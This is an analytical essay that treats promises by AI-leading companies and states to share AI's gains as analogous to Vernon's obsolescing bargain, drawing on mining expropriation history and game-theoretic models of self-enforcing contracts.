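# Obsolescing bargains and investor protection treaties as analogues for AI sharing promises

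## The promise to share and the shift in power that threatens it

States and companies that build advanced artificial intelligence need capital, chips and data from others, and sometimes a rival's agreement to hold back. In return, some offer a sharing promise, which is a commitment to pass on part of the wealth, access or control that AI later brings. The leader is the state or company that makes the promise and expects to gain the most power from advanced AI. The partner is the state, firm or investor that contributes or holds back now and waits for its share.

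The promise to share is at risk because the partner delivers first, and the leader may need nothing more from it by the time the leader's turn comes. Foreign investors face the same problem. A mining company can bargain hard before it digs, but it cannot move the mine afterwards, and the host government can then erode the terms. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Investors and their home governments have tried to protect against it with treaties, arbitration, insurance, escrow and shared ownership. Their experience is some of the best evidence on whether an AI leader could bind itself to its promise.

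### Who has promised what

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the best-known promise. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and committed to using any influence over the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI also promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years, but the company left the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

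A year later, OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing power and put its promise into financial terms (OpenAI, 2019). It set up a "capped-profit" company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times their stake, with lower caps expected for later rounds. Everything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI expected success to bring "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff, so by its own forecast most of the gain would go to the nonprofit. It also warned that it might update the arrangement "as the world changes".

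Six years later, OpenAI replaced the caps on investors' returns with ordinary stock (OpenAI, 2025). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the caps had made sense when it seemed "there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world of many strong AGI companies. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, after the October 2025 reorganisation the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controlled the board and held 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

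Whether the Foundation lost by the exchange depends on how well the company does. The Foundation now gains from the first dollar of growth, and if the company does moderately well, it may end up richer than it would have under the caps. If gains are enormous, the case for which OpenAI designed the caps, the Foundation will receive about a quarter of the excess, plus whatever the warrant adds, instead of all of it. By then OpenAI put its capital needs at hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps trillions, and the investors it still had to attract got stock with no cap on returns.

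OpenAI's newest statement is softer. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promised "universal prosperity" and resistance to the concentration of power, and noted that OpenAI has become "a much larger force in the world" than it was a few years earlier. He wrote that the company will be open about when and why its principles change, which is a weaker promise than not changing them. The German technology site heise online, in *OpenAI redefines its mission*, saw a shift from the Charter towards social and economic questions.

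Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in a 2024 essay that a coalition of democracies hold military superiority ("the stick") and offer the benefits of powerful AI ("the carrot") to countries that support its strategy. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) quotes the essay at length. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. In June 2026 he added that members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and defend one another, and that the coalition would admit less like-minded countries that met its standards "in exchange for the enormous benefits of membership". The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that developing countries appear in this plan only once, as recipients of benefits the coalition "might choose to distribute". Under that wording, the coalition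 could also choose to keep the benefits. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* aims to have the financial benefits of AI "broadly shared", but it presents this as a proposal for public policy, not a pledge by the company.

Researchers have made other proposals. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and banning the spread of dangerous capabilities. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in July 2026, proposes that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown. Several companies in several countries would then advance together, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan relies more on a balance of threats than on a promise. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that each side could destroy the other's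 computing power if it accepted the loss of its own, and criticizes the plan for lacking decision-making procedures.

Middle powers could also build advanced AI themselves instead of waiting for a promise to share it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) urges them to do this together, on the model of Airbus or CERN, before they become more dependent. They would have a lot of catching up to do, since the paper puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%.

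### Money, access and power

These offers differ in what is shared. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), the fullest survey, uses the term benefit sharing for anything done to help people in other countries get the economic or social gains from AI, or get them sooner. It sorts the options into financial proceeds, access to AI systems, and the resources needed to develop AI, such as computing power, data and know-how. A slightly different division, into money, access and power, is more useful for judging whether a promise will hold.

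Sharing money means cash transfers, a development fund, or a share of profits or tax revenue. The recipient can spend a payment as it likes, and the leader cannot easily take it back, but one year's payment does not guarantee the next.

Sharing access means letting others use the systems, for instance through a subsidised connection to models that run in the leader's data centres. This costs the leader little and may happen without any promise, since companies want customers. Dennis and colleagues list this redundancy among the objections to benefit sharing. Access is also the easiest kind of sharing to withdraw. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped exports of computing power for AI to most of the world. The US government has since rescinded the caps, but they showed how much one country can change the terms on which others get AI.

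A leader shares power when it gives a partner something that changes what the partner can do against the leader's wishes. Copies of the model would qualify, as would advanced chips on the partner's soil or a veto over how the leader deploys its systems. Large, irrevocable payments come close to sharing power, as does ownership, such as under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to open shareholding in AI companies to investors worldwide. A leader that fears misuse or competition will share power last, and Adan and colleagues' framework, which bars spreading dangerous capabilities, would forbid some power sharing outright. This is a problem for partners, because the kinds of sharing a leader offers most readily are also the easiest for it to stop.

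A leader in AI might share its gains for altruistic reasons, such as to support growth in poorer countries or to let them shape the technology themselves. Dennis and colleagues also list strategic motives. Sharing can win partners for export controls, open markets for the leader's companies, and reward countries that adopt common safety rules. Clare, Manning and Dennis, summarising the same survey, add that sharing can calm a race by making it less harmful to lose. A rival that expects a decent share of the winner's gains has less reason to cut corners to come first. This works only if the rival believes the offer.

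Sharing for strategic reasons can also turn into pressure. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefits to push weaker ones into policies against their own interests. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) suggests that the word "sharing" may conceal dependency, and cites a discouraging precedent from global health. Countries of the Global Majority (broadly Africa, Asia and Latin America) supplied genetic resources for research in richer countries before there were any benefits to share. Despite several international agreements, they have usually not received the resulting benefits, such as pandemic-related products.

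### Why both sides can want the deal and still fail to make it

Suppose a partner owns chips worth 10 to it in their best other use. The leader will later gain 100 if it has the chips and nothing otherwise, so it promises the partner 30 of the 100 in exchange for the chips. If the leader keeps its promise, the partner ends up 20 better off and the leader 70 better off, so both should sign.

By the time the payment falls due, the leader has been running the partner's chips in its data centres for years. It can pay 30 and keep 70, or pay nothing and keep 100. Because it has already had the partner's help, it weighs the 30 only against what it would lose by refusing. If it would lose nothing, it refuses. The partner can predict this before it ships any chips, so it does not ship them. Both sides lose a deal that would have helped them, even though both understand the situation correctly.

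This is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides want fails because both know that one of them will later gain by breaking it. A more generous offer does not help, since a leader that would refuse to pay 30 has even more reason to refuse to pay 60. Payment in advance would help, but the leader offers a share of future wealth because it does not have that wealth yet.

A state that contributes restraint, by giving up its own AI programme, risks more than an investor does. If the leader breaks its promise to share, both lose their stake, but the state may also find that its engineers have left and the gap has become too wide to close. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study the extreme case, in which a rival fears for its survival and is tempted to attack before the leader pulls ahead.

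The way out is to make the penalty for refusal greater than 30. An enforcer, meaning a third party able to penalize the promise-breaker, can do that, and companies usually have one above them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured when they allowed the restructuring. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission in decisions on safety and security. The profit caps were still removed, so the attorneys general won something for the public but did not preserve the original promise. A sovereign state has no such enforcer above it. The nearest substitute is other states acting together, which works only while they are jointly strong enough to hurt it.

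### Present intentions and later incentives

Patell and Guest define a credible commitment as one that the other side believes the promiser will uphold. In game theory, that belief must rest on the expectation that keeping the promise will be the promiser's rational choice when the time comes. A partner may disbelieve a promise because it doubts that the leader currently wants to keep it, or that the leader will have reason to keep it later.

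A partner may doubt the leader's present intentions because it lacks information about them. The leader can resolve that doubt by building a record of kept promises, talking to the partner regularly over years, or making a sacrifice that an insincere leader would avoid. None of these steps removes doubt about the leader's later incentives. Even a leader that is sincere now may find, once it is much stronger, that it gains by breaking its promise. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem and cite work by the political scientist Robert Powell in which shifting power drives states into conflict even though they know everything about each other.

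They add that intentions themselves change, which they call the type shift problem. Governments lose elections and companies replace their chief executives. Power may also change the people who acquire it, and past conduct is a poor guide because nobody has held this much power before.

Expensive gestures do little to prove a leader's sincerity under these conditions. If burning a large sum of money made its promise believable, a leader that planned to cheat would burn it too, because it would gain even more than a sincere leader by getting the partner's help and then keeping everything. Reputation works somewhat better, but Patell and Guest doubt that it is enough. Voters may not punish their government for breaking a promise to foreigners when the breach makes them richer. Foreign governments can punish a breach by refusing to cooperate later, but this matters less as the leading state's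 need for them declines. Even a dominant state may prefer being admired to being feared, which gives it some reason to keep its promise, but Patell and Guest think this reason is probably too weak to make the promise credible by itself.

If AI multiplies the leader's wealth, Patell and Guest note, an amount that looks huge today may come to look trivial, and a penalty fixed in today's money would deter less. The same growth would make a fixed payment trivial to honour, which is a reason for optimism about modest promises, but it would not make a promised percentage easier to honour, because the amount owed grows with the gains.

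Patell and Guest study restraint, meaning a promise not to threaten other countries' survival, and their conclusions only partly apply to sharing. Sharing is harder for the leader because it must hand something over year after year, rather than just leave others alone. But a partner in an ordinary sharing deal has less at stake than its existence, so it might sensibly accept a 70% chance of being paid, even though a 70% chance of survival would be intolerable. Patell and Guest's more hopeful findings apply well to sharing. When a rival is unsure how strong the leader will become, a moderate increase in confidence may be enough. And if the rival expects to catch up eventually, the commitment only has to last until then.

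### The dispute over decisive strategic advantage

How far incentives shift depends on how strong the leader gets. In the extreme case, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough that it can get the outcomes it prefers against all rivals and keep doing so. Nobody could then force it to keep its promise to share, and it would not have to fear retaliation for breaking that promise.

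In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest case that AI could confer a decisive military advantage, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness*. He argued that automated researchers could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He thought the advantage would probably hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors. Amodei made a similar argument in his 2026 essay, writing that a country with powerful AI facing a rival three years behind could resemble Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen.

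Patell and Guest are much less sure. To be safe from a nuclear rival, a leader must reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could bear, and they cite several analysts who think this requires meeting many demanding technical conditions at once. One of these analysts, Coates, concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to give such an advantage. The Gulf War comparison does not address this problem, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner's case against deterrence relies on machines that nobody had built when he wrote, and nearly all of them would have to work on the first attempt, because a few surviving warheads would be enough to deter. However, the sceptics judge what technology can do by what it has done so far, and rapid automated research could make that a bad guide. Altman's reason for dropping the profit caps, that there would be many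 strong AGI companies, also counts against a single runaway winner, though he was talking about companies rather than armies.

This dispute matters less for sharing promises than one might expect, because a leader can stop sharing without dominating the world. It only needs a particular partner to become unable to inflict losses greater than the value of the share. A small country that supplied data or minerals could lose that leverage quite early, while a nuclear power might never lose it. Fear of a decisive advantage can also wreck a bargain, whether or not the advantage is possible, because the partner acts on what it believes at the time.

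Aschenbrenner's precedent for sharing is a nuclear bargain. He wrote that the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that accepted non-proliferation, and that American military power ultimately backed the arrangement. Because that power belonged to the side making the offer, the United States could enforce the recipients' obligations far more easily than they could enforce its own. An AI leader would be in the same position, possibly with a much larger advantage. Which devices still bind a promise-maker that has become the strongest party?

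## How a bargain decays once the investment is made

Vernon introduced the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book on American multinational companies, with natural resource investments in mind. A host state, the government of the territory where a foreign investment is located, can erode an investor's terms without acting in bad faith. Eden (2000), in *The realist adjusts the sails*, writes that Vernon saw company and state as legitimate institutions with different duties. A company owes its shareholders a profit and a government owes its citizens much more than that, so the two are bound to clash.

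### From generous terms to new demands

Eden, Lenway and Schuler's *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* describes how bargaining power shifts from a company to its host government. Before a mining company invests, it is in a strong position because it can take its money to another country, and it may know how to extract the ore when nobody in the host country does. The host therefore has to offer it something, such as low taxes. Once the company has dug the mine, it has made a sunk investment, meaning it cannot recover or move what it spent. The government can then threaten the mine, and the company has lost the option of threatening to go elsewhere.

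Once the project succeeds, the original terms start to look too generous to the company. Suppose a company explores five sites at a cost of 10 each and finds ore at one. That mine has to earn 50 for the company to break even, but the government of the country with the ore sees a company that spent 10 there and is taking out 50 or more. The high return compensates the company for the risk of finding nothing, but that risk has passed by the time the return is visible. Eden and colleagues note that governments are especially likely to become dissatisfied when a project earns far more than either side expected and the company sends large profits home.

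Meanwhile the host learns the business. Local firms pick up the technology and start to compete, and the government depends less on the foreign company. When the government decides that the investment costs the country more than it brings in, it asks for more. In his last book, Vernon summed up the host's attitude as "What have you done for me lately?" Both sides still gain from the mine, so the host does not usually want it to close. They are fighting over how to divide the gains.

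### What governments took

Expropriation occurs when a state takes property, either outright or gradually through taxes and rules. Researchers disagree about how much gradual taking to count. Duncan (2006), in *Price or politics?*, counts any act that gives the host a larger share of a project than the contract allowed, including seizure, forced sales of shares and taxes aimed at the investor. *Expropriations of Foreign Property and Political Alliances* (2020), a business history, uses a narrower definition that excludes "creeping expropriation", in which a government changes taxes, regulations or access to make an investment less profitable while the investor still owns it. It also separates nationalisation, where the state takes the property for itself, from indigenisation, where the state makes foreigners sell to local owners, as Ghana and Nigeria did.

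Duncan found 50 expropriations between 1960 and 2002 among the largest developing-country exporters of seven minerals, including copper, bauxite and tin. Governments seized company assets in 20 cases, forced the company to give them a larger shareholding in 12, and raised its taxes or other costs in 18.

| Period | Expropriations | Average real mineral price (1960–2002 average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
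| 1960s | 12 | 1.03 |
| 1970s | 37 | 1.32 |
| 1980s | 1 | 1.09 |
| 1990–2002 | 0 | 0.67 |

Expropriations came in bursts. Between 1967 and 1974, Chile, Peru, Zaire and Zambia nationalised all or part of their foreign-owned copper mines. In 1974 and 1975 five bauxite exporters, including Jamaica and Guinea, expropriated too. Mines in which governments held a stake produced 2.5% of the world's copper exports in 1960 and 43% in 1970. Investors' losses varied even within one country. Chile compensated one American copper company almost in full and paid another nothing.

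Nobody has a reliable total for the value of seized assets. Duncan cites an estimate, covering only nationalisations, that developing countries seized $10 billion of foreign assets from 1956 to 1972, nearly a quarter of the foreign investment in place at the end of that period. *Nationalizations and Expropriations of U.S. Direct Private Foreign Investment*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says it is virtually impossible to get complete figures even for American losses.

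Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, reports 598 acts of expropriation across all industries in 79 developing countries from 1960 to 1985. An act is the forced divestment of any number of firms in one industry, in one country, in one year, so seizing hundreds of tea estates could count the same as seizing one huge copper company. Of the more than 300 governments that held power in those countries, 28 committed 374 of the acts.

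Duncan and Kennedy explain the wave differently. Duncan found that governments expropriate in good years, when there is more to take, rather than in bad years, when they are desperate for revenue. Many of the old contracts taxed exports, so when prices rose, the companies' profits grew much faster than the government's income. Political and economic crises made no difference, except in the first few years after independence. Democracies were more likely to expropriate than autocracies, and Australia and Canada also expropriated during price booms.

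Kennedy thinks the main cause was resentment of dependence on foreigners. Of his 28 governments, 19 came to power through coups, revolutions or violent struggles for independence, mostly in former colonies or in countries where foreigners owned the most important industries. Leaders who had overthrown a discredited government saw no reason to honour its contracts. Kennedy's best evidence against the bargaining account is Iran, which had shown it could regulate foreign companies closely and so could have extracted more from them without seizing them, but still expropriated on a massive scale in 1979 and 1980. Kennedy argues that the new rulers wanted the companies gone whatever the consequences, though one could reply that the revolution had driven out the officials who knew how to regulate.

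High prices explain why so many bauxite exporters acted within two years, but not why a government would take over its banks and insurers as well as its mines. Resentment, Kennedy's explanation, accounts for these broad seizures better than it does for the case of Australia.

Expropriation then became rare, and Minor (1994) found in *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992* that it kept declining. This is weaker evidence of safer bargains than it looks. Kennedy lists the reasons Stephen Kobrin gave for the decline. By 1976 governments had already nationalised nearly all the mines and oil fields they cared most about. Colonial memories were fading, and after the oil shocks many countries badly needed foreign capital. Governments had also become good enough at taxing and regulating companies that they had less need to seize them, and an investor can lose as much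 to a tax as to a takeover. Counts of expropriations also leave out the mines that investors never dug because they expected to lose them.

### Hold-up, time inconsistency and shifts of power

Vernon's thesis is close to several other ideas, and it helps to keep them apart because they call for different remedies.

Hold-up can happen when one party makes an investment that is useful only in its dealings with another. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal (2015), in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, explain it with a standard bargaining model, in which each side gets what it would have without a deal plus half of what the deal adds. For example, a mine that costs 40 to build and will earn 100 leaves 60 to share. Before construction, both sides have nothing if talks fail, so each gets 30. After construction, if talks fail, the investor has lost 40 and the host has a mine it could use or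 sell for 40. The deal still adds 60, or 30 each, but now the host ends up with 70 and the investor loses 10, so an investor who expects this does not build.

If the host could not run or sell the mine, and so would gain nothing by taking it, the same calculation would leave the investor 10 ahead. This is why the host's learning the business matters in Vernon's account.

Two companies in this position can go to court or merge. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal point out that a country and a company cannot merge, and that joint ownership of the mine would not solve the problem, because the country could still threaten to withdraw the right to operate it. They add that foreign courts cannot impose heavy penalties on a state that breaks the agreement.

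A government faces time inconsistency when everyone can foresee that the policy that is best for it today will not be best for it later. This can spoil a bargain even if nobody has sunk any money. In Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal's model, the company takes a share P of the income from a resource out of the country. A larger P makes the company invest more, which raises the total income R, but leaves the host a smaller share. The host chooses the P that maximizes (1 − P) × R. As the country's infrastructure and workforce improve, it needs to offer the company less, so the best P falls. Terms that suited the host when it agreed to them look too generous a decade later. The usual remedy is to bind the government in advance. Vernon's bargain suffers from both hold-up and time inconsistency, since the investment is sunk and the host's needs also change.

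The shift of power between states that Patell and Guest fear from AI is broader than the one Vernon describes. His host country gains power over one asset but almost none over the investor's home country. Jamaica could take control of bauxite mines without becoming a match for the United States. Sometimes the host could not even keep control of the asset. Eden and colleagues cite Canada's National Energy Program, which foreign oil companies defeated by moving their rigs out of the country, cancelling new investments and getting the US government to take their side. Most of the evidence on obsolescing bargains therefore comes from cases in which the injured party had a strong state behind it. A partner that an AI leader has overtaken may have no such backer.

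### Doubts about the thesis

By the early 2000s, most scholars of international business thought Vernon's idea was no longer useful. According to Eden and colleagues, they reasoned that governments had largely stopped screening foreign investors and were competing to attract them. Many companies had also kept their original terms or improved on them, especially manufacturers with technology the host country wanted.

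Eden and colleagues propose a political bargaining model in place of Vernon's. In it, companies and governments bargain repeatedly over many kinds of policy that affect an industry. The model doesn't assume that the important bargain happens when the investor enters, or that the investor must lose bargaining power afterwards. The outcome depends on each side's goals, the resources it has that the other side wants, and constraints such as treaties, earlier contracts and domestic pressure groups. A resource is worth what the other side would give for it, which depends on how badly that side needs it and whether it could get it elsewhere. Eden and colleagues treat Vernon's decaying bargain as a special case, which they call useful but rare.

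The new model fits the evidence better, but partly because it rules out so little. It predicts that the side with more bargaining power will get more of what it wants, and almost any result will fit that prediction unless someone measures the power beforehand. The model is more useful for deciding what to ask about a particular bargain. For a sharing promise, one would ask what the leader will still want from the partner in ten years, and who else could supply it.

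In 1998 Vernon described the decade's good relations between investors and host governments as the eye of a hurricane and expected conflict to return. Eden and colleagues saw early signs of this in Russia and Venezuela, and *Expropriations of Foreign Property and Political Alliances* identifies a third wave of seizures in the early twenty-first century. Private power plants often sell to a single state utility under a long contract, which leaves them with no other customer if the utility wants a lower price. *The Obsolescing Bargain Redux*, a Stanford study, reports that investment in such plants in developing countries rose sharply in the 1990s and fell just as sharply after the Asian financial crisis, and that the results for investors and hosts varied widely.

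Karl Sauvant and Louis Wells, who study foreign investment, think investment treaties have stopped the bargain from decaying by preventing governments from renegotiating. The best-known kind is the bilateral investment treaty (BIT), in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. Vernon thought such treaties promised little and were easy to breach. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal think BITs work better than a government's promise in a single contract to leave the terms alone, but have not ended expropriation. Mongolia passed a mining law in 1997 that allowed for such contract promises, typically lasting 20 to 60 years, then introduced a windfall profits tax in 2006. Zambia did much the same in 2008. Both were trying to capture some of the gains from rising resource prices.

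Even if Sauvant and Wells are right, governments still want to renegotiate. Treaties restrain them because someone can penalize a breach. A treaty would therefore give a partner in an AI sharing deal little protection if the AI leader had grown too powerful for anyone to penalize.

### The AI leader as host

In an AI sharing promise, the leader is in the host's position and the partner is in the investor's. If AI succeeds, the share the leader promised when success was uncertain may look excessive. The leader can also skip one of Vernon's stages because it already knows how to build AI, whereas a host government may need years to learn mining.

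The history of expropriation gives partners two reasons to worry. Governments broke mining contracts when prices were high, and a sharing promise matters most if AI turns out to be enormously profitable. New rulers also repudiated what their predecessors had signed, and a leader's next government or chief executive might do the same. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal partly address the problem of high profits by citing research showing that a contract can avoid some hold-ups if it specifies in advance how the terms will change after an event such as a price rise. A sharing promise could lower the partner's percentage once the gains pass a certain level, so that the leader has less reason to break it.

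The rest depends on what the partner contributes, and on whether it can take the contribution back or at least stop supplying more.

Investors can't withdraw capital the leader has already spent, so their protection, which can be strong, lies in the money they have not yet handed over. When OpenAI removed the caps on its investors' returns, the terms moved in the investors' favour, the reverse of Vernon's pattern. The company still needed far more money than it had raised. The change came at the expense of its promise to the public, which had no further money to withhold. Investors will lose their advantage too if the leader becomes able to fund its own growth.

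Chips in the leader's data centres are about as exposed as a mine, because the leader can keep running them after the partner objects. A partner that keeps the chips at home and rents out their computing power can switch them off. A country that manufactures chips also has leverage, because chips become outdated and it can refuse to sell the leader newer ones. But it cannot recall the chips it has already sold, and a leader with very capable AI might learn to make its own.

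Data is the riskiest physical or digital input for a partner to hand over first. The leader can copy it and train on it, and deleting the partner's own records does not remove what the model has learned. The partner has something left to withhold only if the data goes out of date. The countries that supplied genetic resources for health research had the same difficulty.

Energy is different, because the leader needs it every hour and a partner that supplies it can cut it off. The threat works best in the short run, before the leader has built data centres somewhere else. A partner that builds a power station just for the leader also takes on a new risk. Once it has sunk its own money in a plant with one large customer, as the private power producers did in the 1990s, the customer can then ask for a lower price.

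A state that holds back its own AI programme contributes years of development time that it cannot get back. It can resume if the leader breaks its promise, but it falls further behind with every year it waits. Its threat to resume may be credible in the second year but no longer by the tenth, even though it has contributed five times as much by then.

### When the leader's company builds abroad

The positions reverse when a company from the leading state builds data centres in a partner's country, because the partner is then the host. The company has spent money on buildings, cooling systems and power connections that it cannot move, and the partner could tax the site more heavily, ration its electricity or seize it. The site could serve as collateral for a sharing promise, an asset that the promise-maker loses if it breaks its word.

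A data centre is worse collateral than a copper mine, though. Much of its value is in the chips, which the company could ship out if it expected trouble, and which lose much of their value within a few years anyway. A mine can become more valuable over time if the price of copper rises. The host would need skilled engineers to keep a seized data centre useful and, before long, new chips, which the leader might refuse to sell. The host would gain most from seizing a site that held a copy of the leader's best model, so the leader would hesitate to keep a copy there.

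How much the leader would mind losing the site depends on how many others it has. The threat of losing it deters the leader from withholding the share it owes only if the site is worth more to the leader than that share. A company with data centres in dozens of countries might accept the loss of one. But a country that hosted a large part of the leader's computing power when the leader was short of it could do serious damage just by cutting the electricity.

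The law may also work against the partner. If the leader broke its promise and the partner seized a company's data centre in response, a BIT between the two countries could let the company claim compensation from the partner. The partner would have no matching claim for its share unless the sharing promise was part of a treaty or contract that a tribunal could enforce. The leading state could also retaliate on the company's behalf, even though its broken promise had started the dispute.

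## When keeping a promise pays: a worked model

Whether a leader keeps a sharing promise depends on what it would lose by breaking it. A small model quantifies that loss and shows how the leader's choice changes as it grows stronger.

Suppose the leader earns 1,000 a year from AI and owes the partner s = 300 of it. In return, the partner supplies something every year, such as new chips, electricity or access to its market. If the leader stops paying, the partner stops supplying it for good, and from the next year on the leader earns L less each year. This loss is the partner's leverage. No court or stronger state can enforce the deal, so the promise has to be self-enforcing, meaning that the leader gains by keeping it.

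L is usually smaller than the value of what the partner supplies, because the leader can look for a replacement. If the partner's chips bring in 500 a year and another supplier's would bring in 300, the partner's leverage is only 200.

### The leader's choice

Breaking the promise saves money now but costs money later, so whether it pays depends on how much the leader cares about later years. The discount factor, δ, is the present value of one unit received a year from now. If δ is 0.9, then 100 next year is worth 90 today, and 100 in two years is worth 81. One unit every year forever, starting today, is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10 when δ is 0.9.

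A leader that breaks its promise saves s this year and every year after, which is worth s/(1 − δ). It loses L every year from next year on, which is worth δL/(1 − δ). It therefore keeps paying only if

δL ≥ s

With L at 500 and δ at 0.9, the left side is 450, which is more than the 300 payment, so the leader pays. It keeps 700 a year, worth 7,000 in total. Breaking the promise would bring it 1,000 this year and 500 a year afterwards, worth 5,500. With L at 200, breaking the promise brings 1,000 this year and 800 a year afterwards, worth 8,200, which is more than 7,000, so the leader stops paying. A partner with this much leverage can expect at most 180 a year.

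In many models of repeated dealing, a promise holds if the parties are patient enough, because cheating brings a one-time gain and a lasting loss. In this model the leader's gain also lasts, because it never pays again. Tomz and Wright (2008) make the same point about states. A country that fully defaults escapes all the interest and principal it still owed, and one that seizes a foreign company takes the company's future revenue as well. A partner with leverage of 200 therefore cannot get more than 200 a year from the leader, however patient the leader is.

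An impatient leader may still break a promise that a patient one would keep. With L at 500, the leader stops paying 300 if δ falls below 0.6, which could happen if a government expects to lose the next election and cares little about what its successor inherits. Slow retaliation also weakens the promise. If the leader had stockpiled chips, so that the partner's withdrawal took five years to hurt, the leader would pay at most 295 to avoid a loss of 500 a year.

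The partner must also be willing to carry out its threat. Suppose the leader stops paying 300 and then offers 100. The partner may prefer 100 to nothing, and if the leader expects the partner to accept, the leader loses nothing by breaking the promise. So L must be the loss that remains after any settlement the two sides would reach.

### Adding collateral

A partner with too little leverage can ask for collateral. Suppose the leader loses an asset worth C if it breaks its promise. It then compares the payments it would save with two losses, one yearly and one immediate, and keeps paying only if

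δL + (1 − δ)C ≥ s

The factor (1 − δ) converts a one-time loss into its yearly equivalent. At δ = 0.9, losing 1,200 once is as bad as losing 120 a year forever. When L is 200, the partner's leverage covers 180 of the 300, and collateral of 1,200 covers the rest.

The asset must be one that the leader keeps using or earning from, such as a data centre in the partner's territory. If the leader locked money away forever, that money would already be lost, so the leader would have no reason to fear losing it. If it got the money back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and stop paying.

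Suppose AI succeeds, and the leader's income grows tenfold to 10,000. If the leader promised 30% of its income, it owes 3,000 a year. If the partner's leverage is still 200, the collateral must be worth 28,200.

| Leverage (L) | Collateral (C) | Largest yearly payment the leader will keep making |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 450 |
| 200 | 0 | 180 |
| 200 | 1,200 | 300 |
| 200 | 28,200 | 3,000 |

The leader could not have put up 28,200 when it made the promise, because that was 28 times its yearly income. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that in private deals over future windfalls, an escrow account can't hold wealth that does not exist yet. To back a fixed payment of 300, the leader would still have to put up only 1,200. If the partner's leverage had grown tenfold along with the leader's income, the leader would have to put up 12,000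 to back the payment of 3,000. More than half of the 28,200 is therefore needed only because the partner's leverage did not grow with the leader's income.

Tomz and Wright expect the same pattern among host states, which are most tempted to seize property for gain in booms, when they owe investors most. Duncan's record of mineral expropriations fits this. Tomz and Wright also allow that desperate governments may take property in bad years because they need the money more. The small model leaves out desperation because its leader values every unit of money equally.

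### When both sides can see the leverage ending

So far L has stayed the same from year to year. Suppose instead that it is 500 for ten years and then drops to zero, because by year eleven the leader will make its own chips. Suppose also that supplying the leader costs the partner 100 a year, and that the partner delivers before it gets paid.

In year ten the leader has no later withdrawal to fear, so it will take the chips and not pay. The partner can foresee this and will not deliver that year. Since the leader will lose the partner in year ten whatever it does, it has no reason to pay in year nine, and the partner will not deliver then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the deal collapses in year one, ten years before the leader stops needing the partner.

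The two sides could still trade if the leader paid for each delivery in advance. They could not sustain a promise to share later.

The collapse depends on both sides knowing when the leverage will end. If they know only that it has some chance q of vanishing each year, no year is certain to be the last. The leader keeps paying until the leverage vanishes, as long as δ(1 − q)L is at least s. With L at 500, the promise of 300 holds if the yearly risk is at most one in three. Leverage that will probably disappear within a few years can therefore support a promise today, provided nobody can predict the year.

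A partial drop in L does less damage than a drop to zero. If L fell to 200, the leader would still pay up to 180 a year, which is more than the partner's cost of 100. A promise with a declining payment could survive where one with a constant payment would not.

### Investment contracts that enforce themselves

Economists studied this problem for foreign investors long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990), a company decides each year how much to invest in a host country. Chance then determines how much the investment produces, and the host either takes its agreed share or seizes everything. If it seizes everything, the company never invests again. No court can punish the host, so the contract holds only if, in every year, good or bad,

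the host's share this year + the discounted value of its future shares ≥ this year's whole output

This is a stricter test than δL ≥ s in one respect, because the host must resist temptation even in the best year. In one of Thomas and Worrall's examples, an investment of 1 produces 4 in a good year and nothing in a bad one, with equal chances. Their condition then requires a discount factor of at least two-thirds. If the host is less patient than that, the company has to keep its investment below the efficient level forever.

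The company could protect itself by always investing less, but Thomas and Worrall found a better contract, in which the company starts with a small investment and delays the host's share. As the promised payments get closer, the host has more to lose by seizing the output, so the company can safely invest more. In the best contract, the host receives nothing until investment has nearly peaked. After that, the host's share stays high, while the company's expected future returns decline.

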